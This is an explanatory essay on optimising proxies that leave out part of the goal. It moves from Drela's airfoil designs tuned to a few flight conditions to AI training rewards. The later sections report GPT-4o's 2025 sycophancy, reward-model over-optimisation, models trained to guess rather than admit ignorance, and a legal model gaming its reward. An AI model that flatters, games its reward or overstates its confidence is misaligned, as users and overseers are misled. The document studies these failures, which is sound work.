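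Statisticians can subtract this shared error, but Provenzano shows that doing so can make it harder to pick the best proxy. Suppose the true effects on candidate A have a covariance of 1.0 with the true effects on the north star, and those on candidate B have a covariance of 0.8. Shared error adds 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B, so the measured covariances are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting it restores the correct values but shrinks the gap between the candidates from 0.8 to 0.2, while the noise in the estimates stays the same. A company would then need 16 times as many experiments to rank the candidates as reliably as before.

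This works only if the better proxies also have more shared error, as they tended to at Zalando. In the clickbait case, the shared error makes the wrong metric look better, and subtracting it is correct. A company can check which case applies by randomly splitting each experiment's customers, measuring the proxy on one half and the north star on the other, and comparing the two, since separate customers share no sampling error. But even a large archive of experiments may provide little evidence for this check. At Zalando, a few experiments had so much influence that, for a typical candidate, all 262 provided only as much information as about ten equally informative ones.

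## Airfoils optimised for a few flight conditions

Optimising the right quantity can still do damage if the designer measures it under only a few conditions. A wing has to work over a range of speeds, but a computer can test only some of them. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, the aerodynamicist Mark Drela (1998) gave an optimiser more and more freedom to change an *airfoil*, the cross-section of a wing. Drag kept falling at the conditions he tested, but the airfoils became less useful for real flight.

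### Lift, drag and the drag polar

*Lift* is the part of the air's force on a wing that acts at right angles to the oncoming flow, and *drag* is the part that acts along it. Engineers usually work with coefficients, which take out the effects of speed and size:

C_L = L / (½ρV²S) and C_D = D / (½ρV²S).

L and D are lift and drag, ρ is air density, V is speed and S is wing area. In steady level flight, lift has to equal the aircraft's weight, so an aircraft that slows down needs a higher lift coefficient, which the pilot gets by raising the nose.

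The *drag polar* is a curve that gives the drag coefficient at each lift coefficient. An aircraft needs low drag over the whole part of the curve it uses in flight. An optimiser that minimises drag at one lift coefficient leaves out the drag at every other point on the curve.

### An airfoil for a human-powered aircraft

In 1987 Drela designed the DAE-11 airfoil for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft, without numerical optimisation. He later used it as the starting point for an optimiser and as the baseline for judging the results. The optimiser changed the surface by adding waves of different lengths. The height of each wave was a design variable, so adding shorter waves gave the optimiser more *degrees of freedom* (independent ways to change the design) and allowed it to make smaller features.

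With 40 degrees of freedom and only the lift coefficient fixed, the airfoil soon became too thin to build, as Drela expected. The objective did not include strength, and a wing needs a certain thickness to hold its main beams. After several attempts, he settled on constraints that kept the DAE-11's thickness at two places, its front and rear edge angles, and its pitching moment.

The *pitching moment* measures how strongly the air twists the wing nose-up or nose-down. The optimiser kept increasing the nose-down moment, and a wing must be heavier to withstand more twisting. This extra weight matters a great deal in a human-powered aircraft, but a calculation of the airfoil's drag does not include it.

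With these constraints in place, Drela minimised drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25, using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 net degrees of freedom. The drag levelled off as the degrees of freedom increased, which suggests the last airfoil was close to a true optimum, at least among similar shapes. He reports a reduction of 13 per cent, from 0.0994 to 0.0836. Those values give 16 per cent, and both appear to be ten times too large, since the axis of his graph runs from 0.0080 to 0.0100.

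Drela then calculated the whole drag polar and found that drag had fallen only in a range near the sampled lift coefficient. Each increase in the degrees of freedom narrowed that range, until it was almost zero. The airfoils therefore became considerably worse in practice as their scores improved.

The optimiser added a small bump to the wing's surface, which reduced the drag caused by mixing in the airflow. On a slow wing like this one, the layer of air next to the surface flows smoothly at first. Further back it separates from the surface, becomes turbulent and reattaches, enclosing a pocket of stagnant air called a *separation bubble*. Mixing as the flow reattaches creates drag. The bump filled the bubble, so the air could reattach with much less mixing.

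When the lift coefficient changes, the bubble moves but the bump does not. At lower lift, the air separates from the bump and forms a larger bubble than the airfoil would have had without the bump. At higher lift, the flow becomes turbulent ahead of the bump, friction rises quickly, and the wing soon stalls. An optimiser that can change the airfoil's shape only with a few long waves cannot make such a small feature, so its improvements have to work over a wider range.

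### Sampling two and six lift coefficients

Drela next tried *multipoint optimisation*, which minimises a weighted average of the drag at several operating conditions. He expected the aircraft to fly at lift coefficients between 1.0 and 1.5, so he first sampled the two ends of that range. He gave the upper end twice the weight, because otherwise the optimised airfoil performed too poorly in the upper part of the polar, which mattered more. For the third experiment he used six points that extended slightly beyond the range, with weights that rose steadily from 5/45 to 10/45.

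| Lift coefficients sampled | Degrees of freedom needed to approach the optimum | Bumps | Comparison with the DAE-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | 1 | Better only very close to 1.25 |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 60 | 2 | Worse in practice, but less so |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 | 90 | 6 | Slightly better at lower lift, if denser sampling removes the bumps |

Drag on the two- and six-point airfoils dips at each sampled lift coefficient and rises in between, which gives their polars a scalloped shape. Midway between two samples, no bump on the airfoil's surface is in the right place, so the air reattaches in the valley between bumps. The scallops are much shallower with six points than with two, even though the optimiser had more degrees of freedom in the six-point case.

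The six-point airfoil still wasn't ready to build. It had a strongly curved trailing edge, a hollow in its upper surface and changes of curvature underneath, all of which would be difficult to make with the methods used for human-powered aircraft. Much of its surface was also slightly uneven, and optimisation didn't remove these small irregularities because they have almost no effect on drag. The unevenness is damage by drift, whereas the thinning of the unconstrained airfoil came from a direct trade-off between drag and strength.

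*ShapeBench* (2026) includes the six-point problem among its tests for comparing optimisers, and uses the DAE-11 as the expert's design.

### An airfoil near the speed of sound

Drela's other case was the RAE-2822, a well-known airfoil, at conditions like those of a jet airliner. At Mach 0.74, or 0.74 times the speed of sound, air speeds up over the top of the wing until it is supersonic, then slows abruptly in a *shock wave*. The shock adds drag, called wave drag.

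Drela's first attempt fixed the airfoil's thickness at one place, 35 per cent of the way back from the front edge. Drag fell by 40 per cent, but the airfoil became much thinner across the rest of the load-bearing structure. Thickness at one place was a poor proxy for strength, so Drela replaced that constraint with a limit on the average strain in the structure when the wing bends, which roughly fixes the structure's average thickness.

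With the new constraint, the drag coefficient at Mach 0.74 fell by 37 per cent, from 0.0178 to 0.0112. A slight bump halfway along the top slowed the air gradually at that speed, which removed the shock. However, drag increased considerably at lower Mach numbers, where the flatter surface in front of the bump produced a strong shock. Above Mach 0.74, the air accelerated past the bump and formed a strong shock further back.

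Sampling Mach 0.68 as well produced a second bump and no improvement above 0.74. Drela then sampled Mach 0.68, 0.71, 0.74 and 0.76, giving the most weight to the highest. This airfoil looked like a real improvement on the original, and the steep rise in drag began at a higher speed. It still had four slight bumps, a rather thin trailing edge and a hollow underneath. Its nose-down pitching moment also increased, as in the human-powered case, because he had not constrained it here.

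Drela saw no reason why whole wings should be free of these problems. *Multiobjective Aerodynamic Design Optimization of the NASA Common Research Model* (2025) supports this view with calculations for the wing of a model airliner. It finds that the best designs for two cruise conditions conflict, so optimising for one alone is likely to cause undesirably high drag at the other.

### Why more freedom requires more samples

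Drela attributes the failures to how he had stated the problems, because the optimiser had solved each one correctly. A better search would only have found the bump sooner. He also argues that a shape chosen without considering off-design performance is likely to be poor, since "the number of poor airfoils vastly exceeds the number of good airfoils". Amodei and colleagues make a similar argument about random changes to a furnished room.

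He concludes from the pattern of bumps that the number of sampled conditions should grow in proportion to the number of design variables. More variables let the optimiser make smaller features, and the samples must be closer together to stop those features from improving the objective. This takes a lot of computation, because his optimiser typically needed several times as many steps as it had variables, and every step requires a flow calculation for each sampled condition. If the samples increase in proportion to the variables, the number of flow calculations grows roughly with the square of the number of variables, so nine times as many variables would need about 81 times as many calculations.

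Li, Huyse and Padula (2001) proved a version of the rule in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*. Suppose an optimiser adjusts m shape variables to minimise a fixed weighted sum of the drag at r Mach numbers.

1. At the optimum, the weighted sum of the r drag gradients is zero. Otherwise a small step could lower the total.
2. The gradients therefore span at most r − 1 dimensions. If r is no larger than m, at least one change of shape is perpendicular to all of them.
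3. A small step of size t in that direction changes the drag at the sampled Mach numbers only in proportion to t².
4. At any other Mach number whose gradient is not perpendicular to the step, either the step or its reverse lowers drag in proportion to t.

With two sampled speeds and three shape variables, for example, the two gradients lie along a single line. Any small change in the plane perpendicular to that line barely affects drag at either sampled speed, but it may lower drag considerably at a third. The objective does not include the third speed, so it does not steer the optimiser towards this improvement. Li and colleagues conclude that a designer with m shape variables needs at least m + 1 sampled speeds to avoid the problem.

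The proof shows that the optimised airfoil could be improved at other speeds, but not that it is worse there than the original. It also does not show that m + 1 samples are always enough.

The alternative is to limit the optimiser's freedom. *Airfoil optimization using Design-by-Morphing with minimized design-space dimensionality* (2025) uses only 12 shape variables and adds tolerance to stall as a second objective. Drela warns that nobody knows in advance how many variables a problem needs, and that too few may exclude much better designs. Constraints on curvature may exclude them too. He considers optimisation most suitable for problems that already involve several operating conditions or in which outside constraints leave little freedom.

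### Reducing drag at every sampled speed together

Li and colleagues wanted to use fewer samples than their own rule requires for fixed weights. In their *profile optimisation*, the weights change at every step:

1. Calculate the drag at each sampled Mach number and how it responds to each shape variable.
2. Rescale the drags so that each currently counts as 1.
3. Find a change of shape that is predicted to lower all of them by a set share, such as 5 per cent. If several changes would do this, choose the smallest.
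4. Apply the change and repeat until no such improvement remains.

Lowering drag at all the sampled speeds together prevents the optimiser from greatly reducing drag at one speed by raising it at another. Choosing the smallest change in shape also limits drift, because it leaves the shape as it was wherever a change would bring no benefit.

They tested the method on the NACA 0012, an older symmetrical airfoil, between Mach 0.7 and 0.8. The optimiser had 20 shape variables, so their rule would have required 21 samples with fixed weights. They compared the method with ordinary multipoint optimisation and with a method that randomly moves the sampled Mach numbers after each step. The table shows the reduction in drag relative to the original airfoil, measured at 24 Mach numbers.

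| Method and number of samples | Smallest reduction | Average reduction | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile optimisation, 4 | 1.4% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Profile optimisation, 8 | 4.1% | 67.9% | 82.6% |
| Multipoint with fixed weights, 4 | 46.2% | 81.1% | 89.4% |
| Randomly moved samples, 4 | 49.6% | 82.6% | 89.4% |

Profile optimisation produced a smooth airfoil with lower drag than the original at all 24 Mach numbers. The multipoint airfoil had the expected dips in drag at its four sampled speeds, but it had lower drag than the profile-optimised airfoil across the range. On average, the profile-optimised airfoil had about 30 per cent of the original drag and the multipoint airfoil about 19 per cent, so avoiding the dips meant about 60 per cent more drag.

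Profile optimisation stops when no small change lowers drag at every sample, so it can miss a better airfoil that requires temporarily raising drag at one of them. But its result depended little on the number of samples, and a designer short of time can stop early and still have an airfoil that improves on the original across the range. Randomly moving the samples did even better in this test, with no dips and the lowest average drag. However, the calculations left out the air's viscosity, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the airfoils may be somewhat unrealistic.

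The original airfoil was also easy to improve. At a lower lift coefficient, however, it was already almost optimal at the slower speeds, and the profile method increased drag slightly near Mach 0.73 to reduce it greatly above Mach 0.75.

### Optimising range instead of drag

In *Objective Function and Constraints for Robust Transonic Aerofoil Optimization*, Poole, Allen and Rendall (2017) cite the mathematician Cathleen Morawetz's proof that an airfoil with no shock at one speed near that of sound develops a shock when the speed changes slightly. Optimising for a few more speeds does not remove this weakness, so they looked for an objective whose best solution keeps a weak shock.

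The first test minimised drag on the NACA 0012. Optimising at Mach 0.75 alone reduced the drag coefficient from 0.0234 to 0.0011. Adding Mach 0.73 as a second design point doubled the number of flow calculations and gave a drag coefficient of 0.0012 at each speed. Both airfoils still performed poorly away from their design conditions.

Poole and colleagues then maximised M·L/D, the Mach number multiplied by the ratio of lift to drag. A jet's range is proportional to this quantity if the engine's fuel efficiency and the weight of fuel are constant. The optimiser could also vary the cruising speed, but it had to keep M²·C_L constant so that the wing supported the same weight. Flying faster increases range directly but eventually strengthens the shock, so the best design may fly fast enough to cause a little wave drag.

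The first version of the optimisation left out *induced drag*, the drag that any wing of finite length creates in producing lift. For the lightest load considered, the resulting design flew at a slow Mach 0.691, with a high lift coefficient of 0.75 and no shock. Adding induced drag of 0.1·C_L² changed the design to Mach 0.794, with a lift coefficient of 0.57 and a weak shock. With induced drag counted, the second design has an M·L/D of 13.1 and the first only about 8.9 at the speed it was optimised to fly, so leaving out induced drag would reduce the range by about a third.

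At its own design point, the second airfoil has a drag coefficient of 0.0019 before induced drag, compared with 0.0011 for the single-point airfoil. It flies faster, so the difference doesn't directly measure the drag caused by the shock. Poole and colleagues calculated drag over a sweep of Mach numbers and found that the range-optimised airfoil had less drag than the NACA 0012 at every Mach number.

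The amount of induced drag affects whether the method works as intended. An induced-drag coefficient of 0.1 produced a shock for all four loads, while 0.015 generally did not. By the paper's formula, these values correspond to wings with spans about 3 and 21 times their average width. Most airliners fall between the two, so neither set of airfoil results applies directly to them.

*Comparison of Point Design and Range-Based Objectives for Transonic Aerofoil Optimization* (2018) reports that optimising for range takes about as much computation as minimising drag at one point, and that airfoils with shocks had better range over the whole set of operating conditions. Poole, Allen and Rendall (2026) extended the approach to whole wings in *Range-Based Problem with Varying Design Point for Transonic Aerodynamic Wing Optimization*. The resulting wings resembled those from multipoint optimisation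 with a high-speed sample, but their range was less sensitive to changes in speed and lift. The wing calculations also ignored viscosity, so they could not reproduce the separation bubbles that caused trouble on the human-powered aircraft.

### Scoring a whole flight

In *Low-Speed Airfoil Optimization for Improved Off-Design Performance*, Pangas and Gamboa (2025) designed an airfoil for a student competition in which radio-controlled aircraft carry cargo. Each aircraft takes off from a 60-metre runway, has 60 seconds to climb to 100 metres, and then flies as far as it can in 120 seconds. Payload, height and distance contribute equally to the score.

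Their objective combined the predicted score with the airfoil's performance at 17 operating points, compared with seven in an earlier thesis on the same kind of problem. They tried three weights for the score.

| Airfoil | Payload (newtons) | Climb rate (m/s) | Distance (m) | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.64 | 2.823 | 3,254.6 | 853.5 |
| Score weight 0.5 | 18.43 | 2.761 | 3,248.8 | 861.3 |
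| Score weight 1 | 18.84 | 2.727 | 3,244.8 | 865.2 |
| Score weight 2 | 19.14 | 2.705 | 3,241.8 | 868.1 |

(The original score follows from the tables in the paper, whose text gives 854.3.)

Payload rose by 4.5 to 8.5 per cent, while distance fell by less than half a per cent. The climb rate fell by up to 4 per cent, but the aircraft lost no points because it still climbed fast enough to earn the maximum. A team that expected strong winds or a less skilled pilot might have preferred to keep the faster climb.

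Pangas and Gamboa report a smoother drag polar than the one in the earlier thesis, and attribute this to the additional operating points. The two studies also used different objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the added points. The airfoils still became less efficient between the conditions of the take-off run and those of maximum lift, where the objective had no samples. Putting more weight on the score increased the gains during the take-off run but worsened performance at neighbouring conditions, while putting less weight on it gave a smoother polar but a lower score. Each optimisation took more than two days on one computer. The researchers did not test these predictions in flight.

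## What AI training rewards leave out

Airfoil designers could calculate the drag at any speed they had not sampled. AI developers have no such formula for a good answer, so they build the reward from partial measures such as people's preferences, users' votes and automatic tests, each of which leaves out different things. A quality can also decline during training for reasons that have little to do with its omission from the reward, so establishing the cause takes some care.

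### How developers assemble a reward

A *language model* is an AI system that writes text, such as the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates these models. Developers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses to prompts. OpenAI considers whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The result depends on which signals the developers choose and how they weight them.

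| Part of the reward | What it records | Examples of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons by people | Which of two responses a person prefers | The person's reasons |
| Learned reward model | A prediction of those comparisons | Anything the comparisons do not reveal |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether a user liked a response at the time | Whether the response served the user later |
| Check against a known answer | Whether the final answer matches | Whether the model knew or guessed |
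| Tests of computer code | Whether the code works on the tested inputs | Documentation, readability, ease of maintenance |

A reward model gives each response a score r. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores of two responses a and b into a prediction:

P(a person prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If response a scores one point higher than the other response, the predicted chance that the person prefers a is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score new responses without asking anyone, including responses unlike those that people compared.

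### Choices without reasons

A comparison shows what someone chose but not why. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

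Their model shows how much reward an agent can lose through this confusion. An agent moves between a common state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1, and a goal worth M, after which it returns to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε. If, for example, M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move on spends about 100 steps in the common state for each visit to the goal, and earns (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19, per step.

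People like the intermediate state because it leads to the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward the state itself. Suppose it gives the state a reward of 1 instead of the true −1. Under this learned reward, staying there earns 1 per step, while moving on earns (20 + 1)/102, or about 0.21. An optimiser therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

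Marklund and colleagues also prove that a common method of learning rewards can produce this error. If people compare single steps and judge each by where it leads, the method learns the long-term value of each state instead of its immediate reward. In Neth's terms, the learned reward contains the goal but gives the means the wrong weight. Their proof that a slight error leads to the worst outcome covers only the three-state example. They also acknowledge that real reward models are unlikely to mix means and ends in exactly the way their definition requires.

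### Over-optimising a reward model

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of responses ranked by the gold model, then optimised against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

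They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score continued to rise. They measured the amount of optimisation by *KL divergence*, which grows as the probabilities of the responses move away from those of the initial policy. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score is roughly

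d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α represents the initial benefit and β represents how quickly it erodes. The first formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then checked its predictions for values up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores.

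Simple random error cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because independent noise would slow the score's rise but not reverse it, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's bell-curve case. The proxies' errors must therefore have followed another pattern. The gold score is a single number, so the curves do not show which qualities of the responses got worse, nor do they reflect any quality that the gold model ignored.

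The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. This pattern sometimes appears before training has gone through the data once. The survey argues that stronger optimisation systematically pushes a model towards behaviour that the proxy cannot evaluate.

Optimising an inaccurate proxy does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks all responses correctly, so picking the top-scoring response from a larger set cannot systematically lower the true reward. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues, who analysed selection among finished responses and found that the true reward may improve steadily, decline at once,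 or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, optimisation means picking from many responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve, with M comparisons as the only guide. The gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

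where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, allowing more change does not raise the limit, and it risks over-optimisation. More data raises the limit very slowly. Doubling it requires a logarithm four times as large, so if 1 + 2pM is 100, it would have to reach 100 million.

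Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of M, as predicted, though for the smallest proxy the plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of people. They selected among finished responses and did not train a policy.

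### Adding user approval to ChatGPT's reward

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had several parts, including changes to the model's use of memory and newer data. It also added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can press after a response. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

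Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, including most of those about behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release the model measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had reacted well.

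The A/B tests were a weak check on this change because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval would score well on both the reward and the tests.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So a developer can cause damage by adding an indicator as well as by leaving one out. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point more than a frank one on user approval and 0.3 points less on the primary signal. With weights of 0.2 for approval and 0.8 for the primary signal, the frank reply scores 0.04 higher overall. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the flattering reply scores 0.09 higher, and training begins to favour it.

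These weights are invented. OpenAI published neither its own weights nor any measurement of sycophancy before and after the update. It also reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the new signal contributed to the problem is unknown. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

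### Questions that have no answer

For mathematics and many factual questions, developers can drop human approval and base the reward only on whether the model's final answer is correct. The reward is usually 1 if it is and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right gets 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" always gets 0, so training favours guessing.

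Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured the effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four language models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Each problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as ones missing a necessary number.

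All four models refused less often after training. On one set of 600 unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30 per cent, which was already poor, to 8 per cent.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which the model earned the reward only by refusing to answer. The table compares models trained the ordinary way with models trained on this mixture. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and AMC 23 is a set of 40 harder problems from a mathematics competition.

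| Model | Refusals on the unanswerable word problems | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

This remedy worked well for three of the models, though their accuracy fell by a few points on most tests. The smallest model began to refuse often only when 30 per cent of the problems in the mixture were unanswerable. The models also learned to refuse unanswerable factual questions, although all the added problems were mathematical. With 50 per cent unanswerable problems, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on answerable tests fell from about 55 to 45 per cent.

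Some of the lost accuracy may come from faults in the added problems, which another language model wrote. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 87 per cent of that model's changes were correct. Some problems labelled unanswerable may therefore have had an answer, and the reward would have taught the models to refuse them.

The reward rule in this experiment always gave a point for refusing an unanswerable question. Ordinary training contained no such questions, so that part of the rule never applied. Similarly, the airfoil optimiser used the right measure of drag, but at too few speeds.

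### Adding calibration to the reward

A model can also express doubt by giving a confidence level with its answer. It is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that when it claims 70 per cent confidence, it is right 70 per cent of the time. A reward for correctness alone does not depend on confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

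c − (q − c)².

The subtracted term is the *Brier score*, a standard way of grading forecasts. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p², so the model maximises its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance. A guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.04 if the model reports 20 per cent, and −0.6 if it reports 100 per cent.

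Other ways of grading confidence can damage accuracy. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right earns at best −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Earlier methods trained only for calibration and left out accuracy, so a model could also earn full marks by deliberately giving wrong answers and reporting no confidence in them.

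Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between the model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. They calculated it by sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

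| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

According to the paper's summary, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but calibration improved on HotpotQA and worsened only on the other question sets.

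If a model claims certainty for every answer, its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers. The correctness-only model's calibration error did equal its share of wrong answers, at 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other sets, so it probably claimed near certainty almost everywhere. On HotpotQA its accuracy rose by more than its confidence, which narrowed the gap between them, but on the other sets its accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence widened the gap.

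The calibration term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points, but the resulting model was 2.3 points more accurate on the other sets. Its responses were also longer, averaging 249 *tokens* (words or parts of words) against 92 for the correctness-only model, because the researchers had it analyse its own uncertainty before stating a confidence. When they told the trained model to skip the analysis, the average fell to 113 tokens and the calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

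Correctness-only training did not harm everything outside its reward. Average accuracy on the other question sets stayed about the same after training on HotpotQA, and rose from 47.8 to 52.5 per cent after training on mathematics problems in a second experiment. These averages cover five or six sets, so accuracy could have fallen on one of them.

### Forgetting and gaming

Training a model on one task changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, which can weaken abilities the training does not exercise, whatever the reward. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. It can look just like damage caused by leaving something out of the reward, because in both cases something outside the reward gets worse.

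In Song and colleagues' experiments, the reward itself discouraged the quality it left out. The model could refuse any training problem, but refusing never earned a reward, so the model always had an incentive to guess. Forgetting may also have contributed to the decline.

The cause is less clear for calibration. During correctness-only training, Damani and colleagues did not ask the model to state its confidence, so the reward could not directly favour overconfident statements. The model may have drifted towards certainty, or lost the ability to express doubt. Adding calibration to the reward fixed the problem, but this could have worked in either case, because practice can also restore a lost ability.

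Comparing two models with the same reward is more informative. For their experiment with mathematics problems, Damani and colleagues gave one model a short warm-up in which it imitated examples of reasoning about uncertainty, and gave the other no warm-up. Accuracy on other kinds of questions was 47.8 per cent before any training. It fell to 43.8 per cent with the warm-up and rose to 50.9 per cent without it. The reward cannot explain the difference between the two trained models, and Damani and colleagues suggest that the warm-up caused forgetting.

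Gaming shows up differently, because the score rises without the achievement it is supposed to measure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) compares a legal reasoning model before and after reinforcement learning on 320 questions it was not trained on. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, even though the model's proxy reward rose. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and improved on only 4. It had learned to sound like a lawyer, with answers that were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

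Much of the harm came early, between training steps 15 and 45 out of 476, when the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 and accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The KL divergence from the initial policy was still below 0.01, so a small KL divergence does not guarantee that a model's answers are still good. Gao and colleagues had warned against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods, because small, targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially.

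A model can also game its score without getting worse at the task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case, reported by Wahi (2026), in which changing a model's instructions raised its score for matching the expected explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The model had merely copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

### Code that passes its tests

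Developers can reward a model for writing code that passes automatic tests. The tests check what the code does, but people who maintain software also need to read it, document it and change it later. METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, compares the two standards in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each.

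The model worked as an *agent*, meaning it could edit files and run commands by itself. It did not see the maintainers' tests, and METR excluded attempts in which it had found the human solution online, so gaming is an unlikely explanation for the results.

The agent passed all the tests in 38 per cent of its attempts, plus or minus 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to add to the project. Only 4 of the 15 had passed the tests.

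| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from faults in the main function, the problems were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed, although four attempts are too few for a firm comparison. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work had taken. Both projects have high standards for documentation and style, so the same code might be acceptable elsewhere.

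These results show a gap between test scores and quality, but they do not show that training lowered quality. METR tested one finished model, with no earlier version as a baseline. Training may have made the agent's documentation worse, left it unchanged, or improved it more slowly than the code's main function. METR saw decent though incomplete progress on documentation and similar goals, and thought these might be improving about as fast as the main function, from a lower starting point.

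In a follow-up study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of software projects reviewed AI agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed its tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, could not revise their work in response to comments, so METR does not treat the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

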